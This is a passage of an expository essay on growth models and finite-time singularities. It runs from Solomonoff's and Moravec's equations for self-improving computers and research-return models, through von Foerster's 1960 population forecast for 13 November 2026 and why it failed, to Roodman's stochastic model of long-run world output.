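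Knowledge can also make learning easier, as the printing press did. When Mesoudi let the effort needed to learn each idea fall as knowledge grew, progress started slowly, sped up, and then levelled off. It levelled off because he set a minimum of one unit of effort per idea. Without this minimum, learning would eventually take no effort and knowledge would accumulate without limit. The models also ignore specialisation. A chemist can discover a new compound without learning everything that physicists know, although specialists have to spend time coordinating with one another.

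### Computers that help to design computers

Machines might avoid the work of learning almost entirely. Solomonoff pointed out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but its owners could then train others cheaply by copying the contents of its memory. He thought that about ten thousand machines with roughly human problem-solving ability, working on computer science, would match the whole human community of computer scientists.

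At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff expected the cost to halve every two years with twice as many computer scientists, half of them artificial. Suppose for simplicity that each halving then doubles the workforce again. The next halvings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many halvings take 4 years in total.

Solomonoff's own equations are more careful, because they include the money needed to buy the machines:

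dc/dt = Rx

(1/x) dx/dt = Ac

Here c is the total workforce, human and artificial, measured so that the human community counts as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending. Setting A to 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when c is 1. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives x in terms of c, which leads to

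dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, this is close to the quadratic law. R is 1 when a year's budget, at the starting price, buys enough machines to match the human community. Solomonoff gives the time to infinity as 4.62 years for an R of 1, 11.11 years for 0.1, and 21.51 years for 0.01. The exact solution gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Spending a hundredth as much makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

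Starting from 1985 prices, Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand brain-sized computers would cost 100 million dollars after forty years. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to an R of 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036. The date also depended on someone working out a general theory of problem solving by then, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years.

Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before reaching infinity, but that the workforce could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. That estimate depends on the equation holding until six weeks before the blow-up, when the cost of computing would have to halve every 15 days. Past reductions came from radically new hardware, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and Solomonoff admitted that belief in undiscovered technologies was "a faith based on performance of the past". Even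 a workforce a hundred times larger would struggle to design, manufacture and install a new kind of chip in 15 days.

Moravec's 1999 model, where computers produce the knowledge that speeds them up, leaves out spending and needs only two equations:

V = exp(W)

dW/dt = V

W is world knowledge and V is computer speed. The exponential function is there because independent improvements multiply. If a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser type of circuit each double what a computer can do, the three together multiply it by eight. Differentiating the first equation gives

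dV/dt = exp(W) × dW/dt = V × V = V²

In a more realistic version, people keep adding knowledge at a steady rate while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. While V is small, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), where t is negative and reaches zero at the blow-up. This implies very little warning, because the blow-up comes just one doubling time of the earlier exponential after computers match people's contribution. If computer speed had been doubling every two years, the blow-up would come two years after that point.

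Moravec thought that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge may take more computing. But W still became infinite in finite time under weaker equations, such as when V was the exponential of the square root or fourth root of W. The same happened when speed per computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to W, so that total computing power grew as W². Only V = W produced ordinary exponential growth.

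If people have done nearly all the work so far, we cannot tell from past growth which of these equations is right. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models this as a switch from one equation to another. While human engineers of constant intelligence I design the machines, the machines' level A follows dA/dt = kIA and grows exponentially. Once A exceeds I, the machines replace the engineers and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². For illustration, Kendiukhov assumes that computer performance doubles every 18 months and that the human brain starts 100 times ahead of computers. In the model, the machines catch up in 10 years and their level becomes infinite about 2 years later.

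A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain would move the date by less than 5 years, but an error in the exponent could mean there is no such date. Kendiukhov concedes that the current trend cannot show how growth depends on the engineer's intelligence, I. Because I has been constant, decades of steady exponential improvement in computers are compatible with a growth rate proportional to I, its square or its logarithm. The difference would show up only once machines were doing a significant share of the design work.

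### Why Kurzweil preferred double-exponential growth

Ray Kurzweil's "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited," an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses the same two variables as Moravec but assumes a weaker link between them. In his model, computer speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer speed, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil calls this model conservative because, as Moravec also argued, independent innovations multiply one another's effects.

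An exponential does not explain why computers have improved at a rising percentage rate, as Kurzweil's data suggested, so he adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N. These grow exponentially, and knowledge increases in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = cNV

Since V is proportional to W, the relative growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N and, like N, grows exponentially. Knowledge itself therefore grows double-exponentially.

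Kurzweil's appendix notes that "even the modest" dW/dt = W² leads to infinity. He rejected equations of this kind because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with apparently finite matter and energy, and because the trends up to then matched a double exponential. He also derived a double exponential from his argument about internet users.

The finiteness of matter and energy is only a weak reason to prefer a double exponential to a hyperbola, since a double exponential also eventually exceeds any physical limit. Kurzweil writes that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by the time of his book. Under double-exponential growth, the doubling time should eventually shrink by the same factor in each half-century. A fall in equal steps, from three years to two to one, instead fits a hyperbola,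 with a feedback exponent of about 1.03 and a blow-up in the 2050s. Three rounded numbers are not enough to distinguish between the two models, but they do not rule out a blow-up.

The equation also assumes that N, the resources for computing, does not depend on knowledge. Sandberg asks why these resources should grow at a fixed exponential rate if the economy that provides them benefits from knowledge. If knowledge raises N in this way, even slightly, the blow-up returns. For example, if N rises as the tenth root of W, the feedback exponent is 1.1. Kurzweil himself writes in the appendix that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow.

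### Diminishing returns to research

In November 1999, Hal Finney raised a more basic objection to Moravec's equations on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum about the future of technology. Finney, who had presented similar equations, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Bill Brown, another member of the list, thought the diminishing returns were some way off, since there are many ways to make a computer faster.

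Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, thought it a more serious problem that such exercises were reinventing fifty years of economic research. Economists usually assume that each input has diminishing returns on its own, but increasing all inputs together may still have increasing returns. If doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by 62 per cent, and doubling their equipment raises it by 52 per cent, each input has diminishing returns, but doubling both multiplies the rate by about 2.5. Hanson thought the question to ask about any new technology is whether it shifts overall returns from decreasing to increasing.

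The usual way to write down Finney's doubts comes from Charles Jones, whose 1995 work on research and growth separated two effects. One is duplication, where several researchers make the same discovery or get in one another's way. The other is that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If S is the number of researchers and A is the stock of knowledge,

dA/dt = S^λ × A^(1−β)

The parameter λ describes how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. If β is positive, the same research effort produces a smaller percentage increase in knowledge as knowledge accumulates.

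With a constant number of researchers and a positive β, knowledge grows more slowly than any exponential. If the number of researchers grows at a steady n per cent a year, the growth rate of knowledge approaches λn/β per cent a year. So knowledge can grow exponentially simply because a society keeps hiring more researchers. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge declines towards zero.

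AI could close the loop by supplying the researchers. Suppose A measures the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Then S is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

The feedback exponent is 1 + λ − β. Knowledge blows up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than compensate for the increasing difficulty of the problems. The table shows some possible values, with knowledge growing at 2 per cent a year at the start.

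| λ (1 means no duplication) | β (0 means ideas get no harder to find) | Feedback exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Infinite after 50 years |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Infinite after 200 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Doubles every 35 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Doublings take 41, 59, 83 years and so on |

So replacing human researchers with machines does not guarantee even exponential growth. In Kremer's loop, population is proportional to technology if s is 1/2. Accounting for duplicated research and ideas that get harder to find then gives technology the same exponent, 1 + λ − β. Kremer's square law is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0.

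Nobody can derive λ and β from theory, and there is no agreement even on whether λ should be above or below 1 for machines. In an afterthought to the 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that making a machine n times larger would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n. Human scientists communicate through speech, which is slow and leaves out most of what they know, while the parts of one large machine would be able to share information quickly and in full detail. If Solomonoff is right, λ could be greater than 1. But thousands of copies of the same trained model might produce the same ideas, which would make the duplication worse.

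Machines can also contribute as capital, which is where Hanson's point about combining inputs comes in. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a proof that the language model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had written for an example in a 2019 paper by Jones and two co-authors, whose original proof contained an error. In the example, knowledge raises output, part of the output becomes new machines, and the machines help to produce knowledge. The numbers of human workers and researchers stay constant. Growth blows up if

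σr > (1 − p)β

where p is the automated share of the tasks in producing goods and r is the automated share in research. A 1 per cent increase in knowledge raises output by σ per cent. If machines do half the tasks in both and β is 0.5, a σ above 0.5 is enough. So a blow-up does not require machines to replace researchers completely, even if ideas are getting harder to find. The equations are continuous, though, so Ord's objection about the time each round takes applies to them.

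### Inventions made from other inventions

A steam locomotive combines a steam engine, a wagon and rails. If most inventions combine existing ones like this, every new invention increases the number of possible combinations, and progress might speed up without any growth in population or computing power. This is the idea behind the biologist Stuart Kauffman's Theory of the Adjacent Possible. The "adjacent possible" is everything one step away from what already exists.

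How fast the number of possible combinations grows depends on how many components each one can include. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. For large numbers, the number of pairs is about half the square of the number of inventions. If a fixed share of the possible pairs turns into new inventions each year, the number of inventions follows the quadratic law. If combinations can be any size, ten inventions can form 1,023, counting single inventions as combinations, and twenty can form more than a million. In general, M inventions can form 2^M − 1 combinations, so each new invention roughly doubles the total.

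Big combinations are presumably harder to get right. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, allow for this by reducing the chance of success by a constant factor for each extra component. The number of inventions, M, then grows as

dM/dt = νexp(γM)

where ν and γ are constants. This is still a blow-up, because every new invention shortens the wait for the next one by a constant factor. If each additional component makes success ten times less likely, each invention raises the rate of invention by 10 per cent. When the first one takes a year, all the later waits together add up to ten more years. About 25 inventions arrive in the first ten of those eleven years, and infinitely many in the last.

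The equation has the same form as Moravec's, with inventions in place of world knowledge. As in his model, the rate of invention follows the quadratic law, while the number of inventions grows only logarithmically until shortly before the singularity. Bellina and colleagues therefore object to treating hyperbolic growth in the rate of historical milestones as evidence of the same process as hyperbolic growth in population.

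Their own explanation of population growth is less convincing. They treat reproduction as an interaction between pairs, so births are proportional to the number of possible pairs of people. Doubling a population roughly quadruples the number of possible couples but not the number of children, because people do not start a family with everyone they could meet. Kremer's mechanism is a more believable way to derive the same equation.

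Like Ord, Bellina and colleagues stress that the infinity disappears if the model advances in fixed steps, which is how they think real systems usually work. Counting inventions in whole numbers is not enough to remove it, because without a minimum time between events, the waits can shrink towards zero. In Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman's *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020), for example, inventions appear, and occasionally disappear, at random moments. Their model also produces a long period of little growth and then a sudden explosion, and they derive exact formulas for the average time until the explosion and how much that time varies.

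Combinatorial models assume that somebody tries out the combinations. Thirty inventions can be combined in more than a billion ways, so a fixed rate of success per combination would soon require more inventors than there are people. If the number of trials depends on the number of researchers instead, the outcome again depends on λ and β rather than on how fast the number of possible combinations grows. Old inventions also drop out of use. Bellina and colleagues mention a model by Ricard Solé and others in which this ageing prevents the blow-up in some cases.

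New combinations also have to become components of further inventions, or there is no feedback. United States patents are an example of growth without this feedback. The patent office assigns each patent a set of codes for the technologies it uses, and Bellina and colleagues model patents as combinations of these codes. The number of patents has grown exponentially with the number of codes, as a combinatorial model would suggest. But the number of codes grew only linearly until about 1980, so the number of patents grew exponentially over time, with no blow-up.

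## World population data and the forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is the longest record for testing the quadratic law. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to it decades before Kremer and Korotayev modeled population and technology. *Doomsday* explained the growth through cooperation and mentioned inventions only in passing.

### The coalition against nature

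Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The resulting logistic curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in Petri dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two students suspected that it fails for a species that can talk. In game theory terms, animals that cannot communicate play a game with many players, where one animal's gain is mostly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and if a single coalition grows to include everyone, humanity becomes one player with nature as its only opponent. A larger coalition may cope better with hazards and improve living conditions, so growth per head could rise with population instead of falling.

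Von Foerster and colleagues wrote the relative growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The feedback exponent is therefore 1 + 1/k, and the solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

If k is 1, this is the quadratic law. Nothing in the argument about coalitions requires k to be 1, or even close to it, so they estimated it from data. They found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 in encyclopaedias, almanacs and reference works, including a *Harpers Book of Facts* from 1906, and dropped any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit had these constants:

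- t* = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion

The feedback exponent is 2.01, and the curve typically differs from the data by about 7 per cent. They calculated that, using the formula and the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the blow-up date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

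The close fit depended heavily on the particular estimates that Von Foerster and colleagues used. Their formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, whereas Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the population at about 300 million. Von Foerster and colleagues themselves pointed out that the formula also fails in the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

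### How seriously they meant the date

The .87 in 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the fit's error of 5.5 years is too large to identify a day. The choice of the 13th was a joke. That date would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* points out.

The joke was meant to promote birth control. In 1960 pessimists expected population to outrun the food supply, and optimists expected technology to keep up. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists about food, because population had stayed close to their curve through several technological revolutions. But they predicted that our great-great-grandchildren, instead of starving, "will be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would work like a thermostat and hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per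 family. They also mentioned sending people into space, but said the travellers unfortunately could not be allowed to return. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect population to become infinite in 66 years and was using the equation to get attention.

Several mathematicians and demographers objected to the forecast. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes letters in *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the critics argued that the model took too little account of practical limits on how fast people can multiply. Von Foerster and his students defended both the mathematics and the conclusions, and in April 1962 they published a reply, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*.

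In demography, a projection is a calculation of what would happen if certain trends continued, while a forecast is a claim that they will continue. An infinite population can be a valid projection, but it is absurd as a forecast. The 1960 paper mixes the two. Its subtitle is a projection, since it makes the infinity conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. But the text says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and predicts that technology will keep pace for at least three more generations, so the critics had reason to read it as a forecast.

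### Thirty years ahead of the curve, then far behind

The table below compares the formula's values with the actual figures. The actual figures up to 1974 are milestones from Johansen and Sornette, and the later ones are UN estimates. The formula's values are for the middle of each year, and each growth rate is the yearly average since the previous row.

| Year | Actual population, billions | Formula, billions | Actual growth | Growth under the formula |
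|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 | 1.89 | | |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.81 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.56 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2000 | 6.17 | 7.01 | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 2020 | 7.89 | 28.6 | 1.2% | 7.0% |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. The mathematician James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* appeared in *Science* in 1975, when population was already well above the curve. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby followed in 1987 with *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both pieces along with the original exchange. Umpleby's figure for 1980 was 4.414 billion people, 11 per cent more than the formula's 3.969 billion. The German climate-sceptic group EIKE repeats these figures on its website in *Es ist soweit! Laut Science Magazine* (2026).

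SciTechDaily estimates that the formula's total overtook the actual population around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the actual population was still larger in 1994. The disagreement hardly matters, because the two totals were within about 1 per cent of each other in both years. The gap then widened quickly. For mid-2024, the formula gives 76 billion people, while the UN's figure is about 8.2 billion.

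The population growth rate fell below the rate the formula required before the total fell below the curve. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew faster than required and built up a lead. Between 1974 and 1990, it grew more slowly than required, and its lead shrank. Umpleby was therefore right in 1987 that population was ahead of schedule, but it had already stopped following the quadratic law, under which the growth rate has to keep rising. The growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963 according to EIKE, or at 2.1 per cent in 1970 according to Johansen and Sornette. On either account, the decline began at least 20 years before the total fell below the curve.

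The historian Alan MacEachern has pointed out that the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s (reported in UA.News, *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, 2026). That is a real success but a weak test of the hyperbola. A population of 3 billion in 1960 growing at a constant 2 per cent a year would reach 4.46 billion in 1980 and 5.43 billion in 1990, and this exponential is closer than the hyperbola on both dates, though picking 2 per cent takes some hindsight. Three decades of good predictions could not show whether growth was hyperbolic or exponential, because both laws predict similar numbers over such a short period.

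### Why growth slowed

Demographers explain the break by the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve. Birth rates stay high for a while, so population growth speeds up, then slows when birth rates fall too. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the fall in births: families have fewer children once most of them survive, especially as contraception spreads and people move to cities.

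A population that is halfway through this transition can look as if it is following the quadratic law. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, so it climbs as deaths fall, even if nobody has more children. But the death rate can't fall below zero. In an interview with the Austrian news agency APA, carried by News.at, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev said that falling mortality, above all among children, drove most of the growth of recent centuries, and that this source of acceleration was bound to run out. Biological limits on fertility also mean that population can't follow the rest of the hyperbola. If nobody died and there were 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, a rate that few countries have ever exceeded, population would grow by 5 per cent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from 2007 onwards, and 29 per cent a year by mid-2023.

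So the hyperbola had to fail before 2026 even if no family had ever chosen to have fewer children. But the limit on births doesn't explain why growth slowed as early and as much as it did. A population held back only by that limit would keep growing at its maximum rate. Instead the growth rate fell to about 0.9 per cent by 2023, and the UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut that Von Foerster and colleagues called for. Population is still growing because the death rate has fallen too, and because past growth left many people young enough to have children.

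People marked the date with jokes and analyses of why the forecast had failed. Researchers gathered in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference", where, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), they debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. The economist Javier Birchenall discussed the forecast in *Science*, where it had first appeared. According to News.at, he argued that the mathematics was sound and that von Foerster had understood the importance of accelerating growth, but had mistaken a temporary demographic change for a timeless law, when social patterns depend on changing circumstances. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who has long studied population growth, thought that von Foerster and Paul Ehrlich, the author of *The Population Bomb*, had both been right about the past but wrong about the future.

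For von Foerster, even the first half of that is generous.

### One hyperbola or several

Under the quadratic law, 1 divided by the population falls by the same amount every century. Johansen and Sornette's milestones allow a rough check. The falls below are calculated with population in billions.

| Period | Population, billions | Fall in 1/N per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1600 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.10 |
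| 1600 to 1804 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 1804 to 1927 | 1 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 1927 to 1960 | 2 to 3 | 0.51 |
| 1960 to 1974 | 3 to 4 | 0.60 |
| 1974 to 1987 | 4 to 5 | 0.38 |
| 1987 to 1999 | 5 to 6 | 0.28 |

These figures do not lie on one hyperbola. If they did, the last column would be constant, but it is about four times as large in the nineteenth century as it was before 1600, and it has more than halved since the early 1970s. Even between 1804 and 1974, where a hyperbola fits best, it rises by nearly half. Population did, however, grow faster than exponentially for a very long time.

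Much depends on the first row, which relies on an estimate because nobody took a census of the world in the year 1. If the population were only 95 million, as the 1960 formula implies, the first entry would be about 0.55 and the early centuries would look much like the twentieth. The shape of the curve before 1600 therefore depends largely on which estimates of ancient populations are used.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used a longer series, running from 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE to 8.062 billion in 2023. For the early part he combined exponential and hyperbolic growth in one equation:

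dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. Once it is large, the second term dominates and growth approaches the quadratic law. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew more or less exponentially at about 0.036 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. The second term overtook the first around the year 1191. But this curve would have produced only about 0.8 billion people by now. Around 1700 the data turn sharply upwards, and Yakovenko had to start a second curve with new constants and a blow-up date of 2030. It is four times as steep on a plot of 1/N, the same fourfold jump as in the table above. Von Foerster extended his hyperbola over two thousand years, but on Yakovenko's account it describes only about three centuries, from 1700 to 2000.

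The physicist Ron Nielsen, by contrast, has argued that growth was hyperbolic for most of the past 12,000 years apart from some interruptions, with no long stagnation before the Industrial Revolution and no take-off when it came. If he were right, theories in which growth speeds up steadily with population would need no special event around 1700. Yakovenko's fit and the milestones both count against his view, though only as far as the early estimates can be trusted. A jump around 1700 is hard to reconcile with the simple form of Kremer's mechanism, in which a single constant links population to its growth throughout history.

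The blow-up date is no more certain than the shape of the curve. Johansen and Sornette found that many combinations of date and exponent fitted the population data almost equally well. An unconstrained fit gave 2078 and a k of about 1.9, which is close to quadratic-hyperbolic growth. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up as the blow-up approaches. Fits to population, world output and stock market indices then all gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they acknowledged, an extra adjustable quantity is bound to improve a fit. The range also doesn't overlap with the one from the 1960 paper, which ended in 2032. The stated errors cover the uncertainty within each model but not the much larger uncertainty about which model to use.

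Johansen and Sornette knew in 2001 that growth had already slowed. They called this a "rounding-off" of the singularity and attributed it to friction and the finite size of the world. Growth peaked about 80 years before their predicted date. Because 80 years is only 4 per cent of the two millennia they studied, they took the peak as a sign that the change of regime had begun. Their argument has some merit, since growth did change after a long acceleration. But if a slowdown 80 years early counts as support for the date, it is hard to see what population data could have refuted it.

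Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak. His new formula is

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. Far from t* this is almost a hyperbola, but at t* it reaches a maximum and then falls as steeply as it rose. He obtained a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a drop to 5.8 billion by 2062. The data did not produce the peak, though. Any curve of this form has its maximum at t*, so a decline after 2030 follows from the choice of formula and from where the old hyperbola was heading. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier chosen a curve that levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejected it because it places the fastest increase in numbers at t*, when in fact the increase peaked decades before 2030. That is a good reason to reject Kapitza's curve but a weak one to accept his own. If population had simply kept growing at its 2023 rate of 0.9 per cent, it would have passed his maximum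 before the end of 2025.

Yakovenko expects the hyperbola to fail around now because of the length of a human life. A population with 300 years left before t* grows by only a third of a per cent a year, so people notice little change in one lifetime. Eventually the time left is shorter than a human life, and he doubts that a process made of human lives can speed up beyond that point. This is the biological form of Ord's argument about generation times. A child takes about two decades to become a parent or an inventor, and technology hasn't changed that much. Population therefore could never have reached infinity in finite time. But a minimum generation time, like the limit on births, only caps the growth rate, and the demographic transition is still needed to explain why the rate fell.

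### What head counts reveal about knowledge

Even if population had followed a perfect hyperbola up to 1970, that would not determine the growth law of knowledge. In Kremer's model, the same population curve is compatible with a feedback exponent for technology of 1.25 or 4, depending on how strongly the shortage of land limits output. The curve would fix the date on which technology became infinite, but only if we already accepted the model.

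Population data also cannot show what drove the growth. Yakovenko's equations include a second quantity, fitness, which grows in proportion both to itself and to population. He first uses it to represent knowledge, technology, infrastructure and living standards. For the period after 1700, he equates it with the extra carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, because population and carbon dioxide rose in step from 1700 to 2000, and concludes that fossil fuels made the hyperbolic growth possible. The same population data would fit an explanation based on inventions equally well. The two explanations may both be true, since burning fuel on that scale required steam engines and a good deal of chemistry. Telling them apart would require a measure of knowledge that is not derived from population data.

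Population growth is also an unreliable guide to when discoveries were made. A vaccine adds to the stock of knowledge once, when somebody develops it, but it can raise population growth for decades as it reaches more children. The record growth of the 1960s owed much to old discoveries spreading to new places, so it is poor evidence that people were discovering things at a record rate in those years.

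The slowdown since then is just as hard to interpret, because growing knowledge may itself have caused it by leading parents to have two children instead of six. The coming peak in population may matter more directly, since in Charles Jones's equation the growth rate of knowledge declines once the number of researchers stops rising. But countries can still send a larger share of their people into research, and machines may do more of the research. Population data also don't measure the part of technological progress that raises output per person.

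## Economic output over the long run

World output is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. For most of history it rose and fell with population, but in the last two centuries income per person has multiplied as well, which population figures don't capture. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) therefore considered output a better proxy than population for human abilities in recent times. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman chose output as a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. Output is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it also rises when people build more factories or clear more land using methods they already know.

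### How much of the record is assumption

Nobody measured output in the ancient world, so economists estimate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, or $1.6 billion in total. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most of the early population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Brad DeLong, the economist who built the first output series to reach back a million years, still introduces the long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *WEEK 2* (2026), the notes for a graduate course.

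Maddison's estimates of world income per person cover only a few dates before 1500. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, Roodman (2020) filled the gaps by assuming that income rose whenever population did. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population in the series grows 42-fold and income per person by 17 per cent. A test of how output grew in that period is therefore almost a second test of how population grew, using the same uncertain figures. The assumption also makes income per person fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, which is doubtful because historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

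DeLong had instead filled the gaps using the relationship between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. In that period, income per person was $1,165 higher for each additional percentage point of population growth, and DeLong applied this relationship to the previous million years. Roodman doubts that a pattern from a period when people were escaping subsistence also held when they lived at it. Over the first millennium, income per person rises from $404 to $494 in DeLong's estimates but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's later ones.

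DeLong also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000, because the economist William Nordhaus had argued that official statistics miss much of the value of new and better goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Roodman left it out because goods improved before 1800 too, and nobody can say by how much.

A database that climate modellers use lists the uncertainty of its population figures as 1 per cent in 2000, 25 per cent in 1700, 75 per cent in the year 1 and 100 per cent in 10,000 BCE. Published population series rarely differ by more than 30 per cent where they overlap, but they contain figures copied and adjusted from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

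### Kremer's two tests

Kremer had no long output series in 1993, so he tested his theory on population, assuming that income stayed at subsistence. His first test compares the population's growth rate over each interval between estimates, starting a million years ago, with its size at the start of the interval. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated the feedback exponent at 2.03, or 2.22 using only data up to 1960. Both are close to the exponent of 2 in the quadratic law.

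Economic growth was faster when there were many people than when there were few. But writing, money, states and science also appeared as the population grew, and with only one history to study, researchers can't separate their effects from the effect of population size.

Kremer's second test avoids this problem by comparing regions. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. People in all five regions lived by foraging, and for roughly the next ten thousand years they had little or no contact with one another. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them.

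Around 1500, larger landmasses were more densely populated, with roughly 5 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Kremer treated density as a measure of technology, because a population living at subsistence grows until it consumes everything it can produce. Estimates for Tasmania are too imprecise to rank its density against Australia's, but Tasmanians had much simpler tools than Australians, and the population of the even smaller Flinders Island died out.

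This comparison is the best evidence in the debate that population size matters, because geography set the sizes of the regions. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size; the Old World, for example, had more animals suitable for domestication. The Old World was also not a single pool of ideas if Jared Diamond is right that differences in climate between north and south kept innovations from spreading through Africa.

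The ranking is also weak evidence about the growth law. Larger regions come out ahead in Mesoudi's model too, where skill stops rising at a ceiling that depends on the logarithm of population. Measuring the exponent would require each region's growth history, and Roodman gave up on that. For the Americas before 1500, McEvedy and Jones give only seven estimates, spanning more than eleven thousand years.

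### One equation with random shocks

Roodman's own model is a single equation for output, Y:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY + random shocks

The first term is the output that people reinvest in more workers, machines and knowledge. The second allows for wear, death and forgetting. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and they are the main novelty because their effects persist. A plague lowers the level from which all later growth starts, so it can delay that growth by centuries, whereas an error in ordinary curve fitting affects only one data point.

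Data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 give B a value of 0.55 ± 0.05. The feedback exponent is therefore 1.55, which is less than the quadratic law requires and close to the 1.5 in Korotayev and Malkov's curve for output. Half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance of avoiding this blow-up came out at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would keep it from being inevitable.

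If the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE, the median blow-up comes in 1527 CE, but in a sample of twenty simulated histories, one blows up by 3000 BCE and some still have not by 5000 CE. On this account, the growth law made an industrial take-off very likely, but its timing depended largely on chance.

The next table compares the growth of output in Roodman's data with the growth that the fitted equation implies. The last column comes from putting the output midway through each period, on a logarithmic scale, into the equation without the shocks. All rates are continuously compounded.

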